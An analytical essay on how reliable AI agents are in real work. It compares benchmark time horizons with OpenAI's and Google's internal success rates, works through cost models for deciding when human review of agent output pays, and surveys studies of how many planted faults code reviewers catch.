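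When an agent's failures are random across runs, every task is equally risky, so reviewers can't sort tasks by risk. Running a task again helps if a person or an automated check can recognize the good result. Comparing attempts can also reveal an error when nobody knows the right answer. If two versions of the file conversion produce different data from the same input, at least one is wrong.

Agreement between two runs is weaker evidence, because an agent that misunderstands the conversion rules may misunderstand them the same way both times. METR's pass-or-fail scores do not show whether the failed attempts on a task resemble one another, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the consistent failures a comparison of runs would catch.

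Bringing in a different model may not help much either. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 private business tasks. The best model reliably finished about half of the tasks, and the article describes the failures as stable and shared across the leading models. De la Gueronniere built the testing platform that the article promotes, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, when two leading models agree, they may often be making the same mistake.

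Deciding which jobs need review is easiest when the same job recurs. If a company converts similar files every night, an engineer can review the first few dozen conversions and then check less often if they are all correct. A one-off job has no history, and its length may be a poor guide to whether it needs review. On software tasks, Khanal and colleagues found that agents' average score, with credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. On document processing, the score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a manager who sorted document jobs by length would learn almost nothing about which ones needed review.

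Erratic failures may also be easier to train away. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when an agent's success rate is much higher with several attempts than with one, the agent can already produce solutions that it doesn't produce consistently. Further training could make those solutions more frequent, though the size of the gap doesn't predict how well such training will work. If it works, a growing share of the remaining failures will be ones that another attempt can't fix.

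### Can agents predict their own failures?

The easiest way to sort jobs would be to ask the agent how confident it is. Princeton researchers tested this on a general-assistant benchmark and a customer-service simulation. They ran each task five times with reworded instructions and asked the agents how confident they were that they had solved it (AI as Normal Technology, *New Paper*). Over 18 months, accuracy improved substantially and reliability only modestly. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), warns that standard benchmarks can make agents seem readier for consequential work than they are.

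Confidence can be accurate in two senses. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it claims 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which jobs to review.

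Sorting jobs this way depends on discrimination. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that calibration is noticeably better in recent leading models, but that trends in discrimination vary by benchmark. Princeton describes the overall picture as stagnation. De la Gueronniere goes further and says that the models in his data could not detect their own failures.

Even if an agent were fairly good at telling its failures from its successes, many failures would go unreviewed. On 100 jobs like munge_data, the agent gets 68 right and 32 wrong. Suppose it flags 40 for review, including 24 of the 32 failures. The reviewer's workload falls by more than half, but 8 of the 60 unflagged jobs are wrong, so their success rate is 87%. The agent would have to flag 31 of the 32 failures, with the same 16 false alarms, to raise that rate to the 98% that Kwa suggests for critical work that is hard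 to verify.

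## How wide is the gap in real work?

At OpenAI and Google, agents seem to reach 80% success only on jobs of roughly 10 to 15 minutes. On METR's tasks, the best agent's 80% horizon is three to four hours. Part of that difference comes from how each organization measures human time. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons looks about the same in both settings.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI first published success rates for its own researchers' requests in September 2026. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. Real requests don't come with scoring code, so OpenAI used an agentic AI classifier to decide whether each one had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would have taken.

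The figures cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine. Repairing a crashing script usually leaves a clear result, while explaining a disappointing experiment may not. The sample therefore probably over-represents work that a program could almost have scored, as on a benchmark.

OpenAI also dropped the tasks whose outcome the classifier was unsure about. Suppose 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. On its graph of success over time, the company left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

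Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They may have rescued a failing run in some cases and only answered a question in others. METR's agents work alone, so a success with help isn't equivalent to a pass on METR's tasks. It isn't quite the same as human review either, because the researcher steers the work before it is finished. A reviewer who saw only the end result would probably see more failures than the overall success rate suggests.

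### The ratio between the horizons at OpenAI

The November report measures how often agents completed tasks on their own. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that OpenAI had updated its method by then, so the two reports don't form a single series. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

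These four numbers give a crude estimate of both horizons if we assume the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. In October, the odds of success were 46 to 54 for the shorter group and 35 to 65 for the longer one. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, so the slope of METR's logistic curve would be log 1.58 / log 2, or 0.66.

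| Month | Success, 2–4 h | Success, 4–8 h | Slope β | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 1.0 | 51 min | 13 min | 4 |
| October | 46% | 35% | 0.66 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 8 |

The October ratio of eight is within the range of METR's published figures, which mostly run from five to eleven, so it gives no sign that the gap closes in real work.

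The 80% column is much less reliable than the 50% column because its values come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. The small rise from 13 to 16 minutes therefore doesn't show that agents barely improved on short tasks.

### Success by kind of work

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI gives three of the rates below, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report.

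| Kind of work | Estimated unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

With a slope of 0.66, a task would have to become about forty times longer for its success rate to fall from 79% to 25%. Monitoring requests may be shorter on average than serving requests, which could explain some of the difference in success, but length could explain all of it only if serving requests were about forty times longer.

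Success rates vary less across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar.

A manager at OpenAI who sent every two-hour job to a reviewer would therefore treat jobs with very different risks the same way. She would do better to sort jobs first by kind of work, then by length.

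Agents can still be valuable to people who have to check their work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Researchers also complained that agents produce "AI slop", poor work that needs close review before anyone builds on it at scale. The preference and the complaint are compatible if researchers can spot the poor work quickly.

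### Google's chart and Naam's estimate

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new frontier model on 30 September. According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a chart of success by task length with the release that is much like OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

Naam puts the 80% mark at about 9 minutes on Google's data and 16 minutes on OpenAI's. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data give directly, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The October row above also shows 16 minutes, but without that allowance. Agents at OpenAI may therefore do somewhat worse on short jobs than the curve through the longer jobs implies, which would make the real ratio greater than eight.

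Naam then compares these figures with his estimates of current models' 80% horizons on METR's scale, which are about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. The estimates are 33 times longer than the figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one for Google. METR did not measure these horizons. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points.

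He reads a benchmark time horizon of 4 hours off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the figure for OpenAI and 27 times the figure for Google. These gaps are still large, but about half of the OpenAI gap comes from extrapolating beyond the tasks METR has used.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes modest effects on the company's AI research and development: no significant end-to-end acceleration, and automation of some components with humans still involved.

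### Whose minutes?

METR times people who are new to the task. On METR's own repository, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, her 16-minute job might take METR's testers between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours at the same ratios. Google's 9-minute job would take them between 45 minutes and 2 hours 42 minutes.

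The correction could therefore close the whole gap with the 4-hour horizon at OpenAI, and most of it at Google. Naam acknowledges this problem and replies that his discrepancies are much larger than the expected difference between experts and generalists, which he puts at tenfold at most. But a tenfold correction would reduce his factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four, and much of the rest could come from the extrapolated horizons.

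The correction is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues studied only a few issues from one repository, and OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates were for an ordinary skilled programmer, OpenAI's time estimates are already close to METR's, and Naam's gap is mostly real.

If inside knowledge shortened every job by the same factor, measuring jobs by the expert's time would shorten both horizons but leave the ratio between them unchanged. In practice, inside knowledge saves hours on some jobs and none on others. That extra variation would flatten the curve of AI success rate against the expert's time and widen the ratio.

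### Ambiguous and impossible requests

People have completed most of METR's tasks, but researchers at work sometimes make requests that are unclear or impossible. So Naam's allowance for such requests is reasonable for comparing agents' ability with METR's results.

Even a few impossible requests have a large effect on the 80% horizon. The imaginary agent from earlier has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, a slope of 1 and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If one request in ten is impossible at every length, the agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones (odds of eight to one) to succeed on 80% of all requests. It can do that only on jobs of up to 15 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls by half. Its 50% horizon falls much less, from 120 minutes to 96.

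Impossible requests therefore raise the ratio from 4 to 6.4 without changing the agent's ability. If one request in five were impossible, the agent would not succeed 80% of the time on jobs of any length.

Someone deciding what to review should include these requests. An agent given an impossible request may still return something that looks finished, and the reviewer has to deal with it no matter who is to blame. But a low 80% horizon in a workplace can be a sign of bad instructions, and writing clearer requests might take less work than reviewing the results.

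### Which tasks people hand over

METR gives every agent the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and change their choices as they learn what agents can do. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what people delegate.

The bias could go either way. Researchers who learn that agents are good at monitoring and bad at serving code will hand over more monitoring, and the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. But researchers may also start assigning harder tasks, which would lower it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes users moving to harder and longer tasks as Codex, its coding agent, improved. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave Codex at least one task that would take a person over an hour. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates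 the agents' improvement.

A shift between kinds of work probably can't explain the whole rise. The best and worst rates in the table are 54 points apart, so for such a shift alone to add 23 points, about 43% of all delegated tasks would have to move from the worst kind to the best. Researchers could also have picked easier tasks within each kind, which the table would not show.

Short tasks have their own selection problem. A researcher may do an easy ten-minute job herself, because explaining it takes almost as long, and delegate the ten-minute jobs that look awkward. The agent's record on short jobs would then understate its ability. This might explain some of the gap between METR's figure in hours and Naam's in minutes, but measuring how much would require an experiment with randomly assigned tasks.

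### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

A success rate also depends on who judges success. METR compared two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and 4 hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, tried to resolve each one.

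METR first ran the tests that the original human programmers had written, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 points), roughly as expected from its 50% horizon of about an hour. METR then picked one run per task and checked by hand whether the code could go into the project without substantial further work. It excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, which left 15 submissions.

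None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. Of these four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a central function that was wrong.

With 15 failures in 15 attempts, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 18%, but even that is far below 50%. The issues were close to the agent's 50% horizon when judged by the tests but well beyond it by a careful maintainer's standard, so its 50% and high-reliability horizons for usable code were probably both much shorter than an hour.

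The rejected code still had some value. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed the tests would need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work from scratch. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for those that failed. If these estimates are right, even a failed attempt could save time, and review might be worthwhile on tasks beyond the 50% horizon. But they are very rough guesses by METR's staff, who compared each submission with the human version and did not make the repairs.

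Tests can also be too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks from real projects. OpenAI's AI-assisted review flagged 200 of them as flawed, and five experienced developers put the number at 249. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions, and others rejected code that worked. In one case, the instructions specified a single space and the hidden test required two.

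Such flaws affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% one, for the same reason that impossible requests do. They also mean that a gap between test results and human judgement does not necessarily show that the tests overestimate the agent.

Agents have improved a great deal since METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That agent had only basic tools, and both projects demand more documentation and testing than most software, so reviewers would have had fewer objections to a throwaway script. METR also thought that agents might be improving at documentation and code quality as fast as at core functions, but from a lower starting point. OpenAI's researchers still believed in November 2026 that they judged code quality better than their agents did, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. So the problem remains, though the rejection rate is probably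 now lower than 15 out of 15.

### Using the benchmark band in a workplace

The ratio between the 50% and high-reliability horizons carries over to real work better than the horizons themselves. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizons range from about 70 minutes at high reliability to 12 hours at 50%. Maintainers who know their own code work faster than contractors, so for such a team we can divide these figures by five, the low end of the estimated speed difference. That gives a range of 14 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes. The crude October estimate for OpenAI ranges from 16 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes.

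The match is partly luck. OpenAI's researchers were using stronger models than Opus 4.6 by October, so their agents should have had longer horizons, and dividing by 18 would give a range of 4 to 40 minutes. Still, the comparison suggests that METR's figures in hours and OpenAI's in minutes are less contradictory than they look. It also suggests that a manager who treats the hours on METR's chart as her own engineers' hours will trust agents with jobs that are much too long.

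OpenAI is also an unusually favourable place for agents. Its staff know the models well, and in October the median researcher's daily model use was worth $2,400 at list prices. Agents may succeed less often on jobs of the same length at a firm with older software, less experience and a smaller budget.

A manager could get a more useful estimate from her own records by having the people who would normally accept the work judge a few dozen jobs of each kind. If 40 of 50 jobs succeeded, the estimated range for the true success rate would be about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to distinguish OpenAI's monitoring tasks from its serving code, but not to show whether an agent's true rate has passed 80%.

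## When is a reviewed agent cheaper than an unreviewed one or a person?

Even if a manager knows from her records that an agent gets 80% of a certain kind of job right, she has to compare the costs of an unreviewed agent, a reviewed agent and a person working alone to decide whether to pay for review. The reviewed agent is usually cheapest over some middle range of success rates, but tasks between the 50% and 80% horizons can all fall outside that range.

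### What each option costs

The comparison needs seven quantities. The example values are invented, in units where a person's labour on the job costs 100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | the agent's success rate on this kind of job | varies |
| a | cost of running the agent once | 2.5 |
| r | cost of checking the result | 20 |
| d | share of faulty results that the reviewer catches | 0.8 |
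| f | share of good results that the reviewer wrongly rejects | 0.05 |
| L | loss from a faulty result that gets through | 500 |
| w | cost of having a person do the job | 125 |

People make mistakes too. If the person gets 5% of these jobs wrong, w is the cost of her labour plus the expected loss from her errors, or 100 + 0.05 × 500 = 125.

An unreviewed agent costs its running cost plus the loss from every fault:

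a + (1 − p)·L

With a reviewer, the firm pays for the agent and the check on every job. If the reviewer catches a fault, a person redoes the job at cost w. If he misses it, the firm loses L. If he rejects good work by mistake, the firm pays w for nothing. The expected cost is

a + r + (1 − p)·[d·w + (1 − d)·L] + p·f·w

Subtracting one expression from the other gives the break-even rule. Review beats no review when

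(1 − p)·d·(L − w) > r + p·f·w

The left side is what review saves. The reviewer catches a fault in (1 − p)·d of all jobs, and each catch replaces a loss of L with a cost of w. The right side is what review costs, including the cost of needlessly redoing good work. If L is smaller than w, review never pays, because accepting the fault is cheaper than redoing the job.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a shorter rule for software that reads individual fields from financial documents. Review pays when the chance that a field is correct is below 1 − e − r/L, where e is the chance that it is still wrong after review, r is the cost of the check and L is the loss from an error. If r is 20, L is 500 and e is 2%, the threshold is 94%. The rule has no term for redoing the work, which is reasonable when the reviewer can retype a field in seconds.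 Under either rule, a firm that sets one confidence threshold for all its work will review some jobs needlessly and skip others that need review.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, the three options cost the following, rounded to whole units:

| Agent's success rate | Unreviewed agent | Reviewed agent | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 353 | 164 | 125 |
| 50% | 253 | 126 | 125 |
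| 80% | 103 | 68 | 125 |
| 95% | 28 | 38 | 125 |

The reviewed agent is cheapest when the agent's success rate is between about 50% and 91%. At 95%, a reviewer would catch four faults in every hundred jobs and save 1,500, but the hundred checks would cost 2,000, and redoing good work rejected by mistake would cost almost 600 more.

If a missed fault costs 2,000 instead of 500, the range becomes about 0.70 to 0.98. The upper end rises because each fault the reviewer catches saves more. The lower end rises because the reviewer still misses a fifth of the faults, so a weak agent with a reviewer lets through more of them than a person who errs 5% of the time, and each one now costs more.

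The quality of review mostly affects the lower end of the range where the reviewed agent is cheapest. With L back at 500, that range runs from 0.30 to 0.93 if the reviewer catches 95% of faults, and from 0.64 to 0.89 if the reviewer catches 60%. *READY or Not* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in rules for deploying agents in companies. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 rules sent every case to a person.

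*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure called the Verification Tax, which divides the cost of checks and rework by the cost of generating the work, but it warns against minimizing this ratio. In the worked example, at 80% success, checks and rework cost 45 and the agent costs 2.5, so the ratio is 18. Review is still the cheapest option. The ratio is high because the agent costs so little, and a manager who tried to lower it by skipping checks would lose money.

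The success rate also has to be the rate for the specific job. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about AI tools in general. Suppose an agent averages 75% on a group of jobs because it always gets one half of them right and succeeds 50% of the time on the other half. Reviewing all of them costs 77 per job. A manager who can tell the two halves apart leaves the first unreviewed and gives the second to a person, for an average cost of 64 per job.

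### The review range in hours

METR's logistic curve converts these success rates into task lengths. The next table shows the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon a tenth as long, so the band runs from 72 minutes to 12 hours. The other values are unchanged except w, which changes with L.

| Loss L | Cost of a check r | Success rates where review is cheapest | Task lengths |
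|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 32 to 57 h |
| 500 | 5 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 3 min to 20 h |
| 500 | 20 | 0.50 to 0.91 | 14 min to 12 h |
| 500 | 40 | 0.61 to 0.85 | 41 min to 6 h |
| 500 | 60 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 1 h 25 min to 2 h 43 min |
| 500 | 70 | none | none |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 1 min to 3 h |

In the third row, the review range ends almost exactly at the 50% horizon, but this is a coincidence of the chosen values. When stakes are low, as in the first row, the whole range lies beyond the 50% horizon, because on shorter jobs the occasional fault costs too little to justify a check.

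Very high stakes shift the review range toward shorter tasks. Labour costs then hardly matter, so the reviewed agent is cheaper only if it lets through fewer faults than the person. With these values of d and f, that requires a success rate above 80%, so the whole range lies below the 80% horizon. The range depends on the stakes and the cost of checking, and the calculation doesn't tie it to either 50% or 80%.

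The shortest lengths come from extending the fitted curve far beyond its data. If the agent's risk of failure per minute were constant instead, the 14 minutes in the third row would become an hour and a half, and the one minute in the last row would become 22 minutes. If 3% of jobs failed regardless of length, no job in the last row would be short enough to leave unreviewed.

The table also assumes that every cost grows in proportion to the length of the job. But a wrong digit in a payment may cost the same whether the job took five minutes or five hours. The potential loss is then larger relative to the labour cost on short jobs, so review can be worthwhile on shorter jobs than the table suggests. The cost of checking may not grow in proportion either. In his note for METR, Kwa expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each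 intervention will take a person longer.

### When a check costs nearly as much as the work

At a loss of 500, review is no longer the cheapest option at any success rate once a check costs about 69, a little over two-thirds of what the person's labour costs. The person is then cheaper below a success rate of about 75%, and the unreviewed agent is cheaper above it.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulated firms. A tool whose output people review in full still pays for itself when checking costs much less than the work, as when software extracts fields from documents. It doesn't pay for itself if checking costs nearly as much as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement. A maintainer who could fix an issue herself in 5 minutes is close to the second case.

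*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses records of one clinician reading chest X-rays for 38 cases. The clinician was right on 45% of the cases when working alone and 39% with the AI's output available. The AI alone was right on 37%. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Working with the AI took the clinician about two-thirds as long as working alone.

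On these figures, the combination is cheaper than the AI alone only if a wrong reading costs more than about 25 times as much as the clinician's time on a case, and cheaper than the clinician alone only if it costs less than about 6 times as much. The combination is therefore never the cheapest of the three. But the differences in accuracy are only one or two cases out of 38, so this example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about radiology.

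Expensive checks can still pay when the stakes are high enough. With a loss of 2,000, review is cheapest at some success rates even if a check costs 130, more than the work itself. At those rates, the agent and the reviewer together make fewer mistakes than a single person. But at those stakes a firm should also consider having a second person check the first. If that check costs 20, it lowers the cost of human work from 200 to about 158 and raises the success rate the reviewed agent needs to compete from 0.70 to 0.77.

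Reviewers' time also becomes more expensive when they have too much to check. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worker who reviews AI output while other jobs wait. Each minute of review delays the whole queue, so as the queue grows, the worker does best to check only the riskier drafts. Giving reviewers more agents to watch therefore raises r even if their pay stays the same. When there isn't time to review everything, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that reviewers should take the cases with the largest expected saving first, and that each extra hour of review then brings a smaller return.

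### All or nothing?

Under the break-even rule, it is best to review either all jobs of one kind or none, so the best policy can switch abruptly when an agent improves slightly. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a worker who can do a job herself, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. Small differences in her ability to spot errors can change which option she chooses.

Partial review makes more sense when an agent's actions build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that errors spread through unreviewed actions, so the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed. In the paper's example, 78% of actions go unreviewed if an agent's basic expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and 8% if it is 80% of that cost. If errors didn't spread, neither agent would be worth reviewing.

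In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts against company accounts, and the prompt gave it the relevant costs. It followed the all-or-nothing rule in almost every review, switching between checking nothing and checking everything near the break-even point. Partial checks were worth something in this set-up, so the reviewer lost some value by rarely making them. The experiment shows little about people, who aren't usually given the costs.

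### If the reviewer never misses a fault

The best-known published calculation comes from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated the cost of trying a model once and fixing the work if it isn't good enough. A professional needed 404 minutes on average for one of their tasks, worth $361 at typical wages, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, worth $86. With H for the professional's cost, the expected cost of trying the model first is

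a + r + (1 − p)·H

This is the reviewed agent's cost from the worked example, assuming a perfect reviewer and a person who never errs. It is lower than the professional's cost when p is greater than (a + r)/H, or about 24% for these tasks. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time, so going straight to the professional cost 1.18 times as much as trying GPT-5 first. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so trying it first made the work more expensive.

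A break-even success rate of 24% corresponds to tasks far longer than the 50% horizon. The worked example has a similar ratio of checking cost to labour cost, but its lower threshold is 50%, mainly because its reviewer misses a fifth of the faults. A reviewer who caught every fault and rejected no good work would reduce that threshold to 18%.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic, which is less than 2% of all tasks. Using the model without review would save about $360 a task, so catastrophes alone would cancel the saving if each cost around $20,000. But the experts most often rated the losing entries "acceptable but subpar", so the success rate would be higher than 39% for a firm that would accept such work.

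*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that a reviewer always recognizes a failure. In its model, the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and a person checks each attempt. The expected cost is r/p, where r is the cost of one check and p is the success rate, so using AI for a single step is worthwhile if r/p is less than the cost of doing the step by hand.

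They then let the agent carry out several steps before a single check. In their example, a person would need 25 units of time for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. The agent succeeds on 95%, 30% and 90% of attempts respectively, so it completes all three about 26% of the time. But checking the final result takes only 4 units, so the expected time is 4/0.2565, or about 15.6 units. Having a person do the first two steps and the agent the third would take 35.4.

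So an agent that fails three times out of four can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. This result depends on each attempt having an independent chance of success. If an agent fails a task every time, the firm would keep paying for checks and get nothing. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a longer chain takes no more time than checking its last step. That is plausible for a script with a visible output, but less so for a report whose errors began three steps earlier.

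### Who pays for the missed faults

By GDPval's figures, even a perfect model would make the work only about four times cheaper if someone spent 109 minutes on each check. Without review, GPT-5 would make it 474 times cheaper. This is why several economists now treat verification as the scarce input and AI output as abundant.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider two costs for every task: the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the result. Automation pays if the agent costs less than a person's wage, and verification is affordable if it costs less than the most the firm would pay for it. They expect computing power to keep lowering the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. In their model, verification also costs more the longer an outcome takes to become known, which ranges from milliseconds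 for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. Experts can judge faster than novices, but they charge more.

The worrying tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will deploy agents on them anyway, because the firms keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm. Such a firm applies the break-even rule with an L smaller than the true loss.

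The prediction seems sound where harm falls on outsiders, but the two-cost test omits the agent's success rate. If an agent gets a cheap, low-stakes task right 99.9% of the time, it doesn't matter whether checking its work is affordable. How dangerous this category of tasks is depends on how often agents fail at them, which the theory doesn't measure.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. Huang and colleagues distinguish the loss to the worker who decides whether to check from the loss to her employer. In the worked example at 80% success, checking is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than about 267 from a missed fault. If the firm would lose 500 but the employee only the equivalent of 200, it is rational for her to skip the check, even though the firm would be better off if she did it. A more capable agent can make this worse, because people who are bad at spotting errors are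 then tempted to stop doing the work themselves.

### When the agent itself is expensive

The worked example assumes the agent costs almost nothing, but in open-ended work such as optimizing software, an agent can spend thousands of dollars on experiments. For these cases, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

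METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the effort behind past improvements suggested that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR then let six models work alone with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

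The figures depend heavily on the estimated human cost. For Claude Opus 4.8, the horizon is $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric ...* reports that METR had not tested the newest models.

Checking mattered even though METR was comparing agents and people working separately. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but these turned out to be noise when METR re-ran their solutions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, but the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% and 50% of those gains came from changes worth merging. An unreviewed agent would have delivered the brittle changes too. At $2,500 per 1%, the usable gains are worth roughly $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

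The expenditure horizon's only curve for an agent and a person working together is hypothetical. METR draws it as better than either alone, but cautions that people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people without it. Measuring the combination would take an experiment comparing people with and without AI help, which METR says is difficult to organize.

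## What does human review cost, and how many errors does it catch?

The worked example assumed that a check takes a fifth of the labour a person would need to do the task, and catches 80% of faults. Experiments suggest checks take a little more labour and catch far fewer faults. In GDPval, professionals took about 27% as long to assess a piece of work as to produce one. In experiments on code, developers found about half of the faults researchers had planted.

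The share of faults that review catches has the larger effect. The table shows the worked example with several values, assuming a loss of 500 from each missed fault and an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Share of faults caught | Cost of a check | Success rates where review is cheapest | Task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 0.50 to 0.91 | 14 min to 12 h |
| 50% | 20 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 33 min to 3 h 17 min |
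| 50% | 27 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 53 min to 2 h 45 min |
| 30% | 20 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 1 h 29 min to 1 h 59 min |
| 30% | 27 | none | none |

If a reviewer catches half the faults, the review range starts below the agent's 80% horizon of 72 minutes and ends above it, but far below the 50% horizon. If the reviewer catches 30%, the range almost disappears.

### How long a check takes

The 27% is based on two kinds of measurement. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts how long their own tasks took, but used software to record how long graders spent reviewing a task the first time they saw it. A grader only has to decide whether the model's work is better than a person's. An accountant who will sign the result may have to trace every figure to its source, which could take longer.

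The estimate overstates the cost of review in other ways too. Reviewers get faster as they become used to a model's work. Many firms also have a supervisor check what a professional produces, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not count that time. At such a firm, reviewing an agent's work adds less than the full review time.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code reviews. Only 9% of the people they contacted gave usable answers, so developers with strong feelings about review may be over-represented.

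Reviewers seem to spend longer on code that they believe an AI wrote. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four short Python files in front of an eye tracker. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex.

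Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign of equal thoroughness. The researchers had planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score who found them. The extra time raised the cost of a check, but without those scores nobody knows whether it also raised the share of faults caught.

### How many faults reviewers find

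In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files of about 50 lines each. Two of the files contained a bug. In one, a discount rule left out customers at membership level 2. In the other, a missing line made the program charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost. The participants didn't know anyone had planted bugs.

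Of the participants, 49% found the discount bug and 47% found the shipping bug. Only a quarter found both, and 28% found neither.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report a similar figure in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Their 29 developers could run the programs and the tests, but the median review without AI help still found only 50% of the problems. Most of these problems concerned structure or documentation and would not have caused wrong results, so missing one would usually cost less than a wrong shipping charge.

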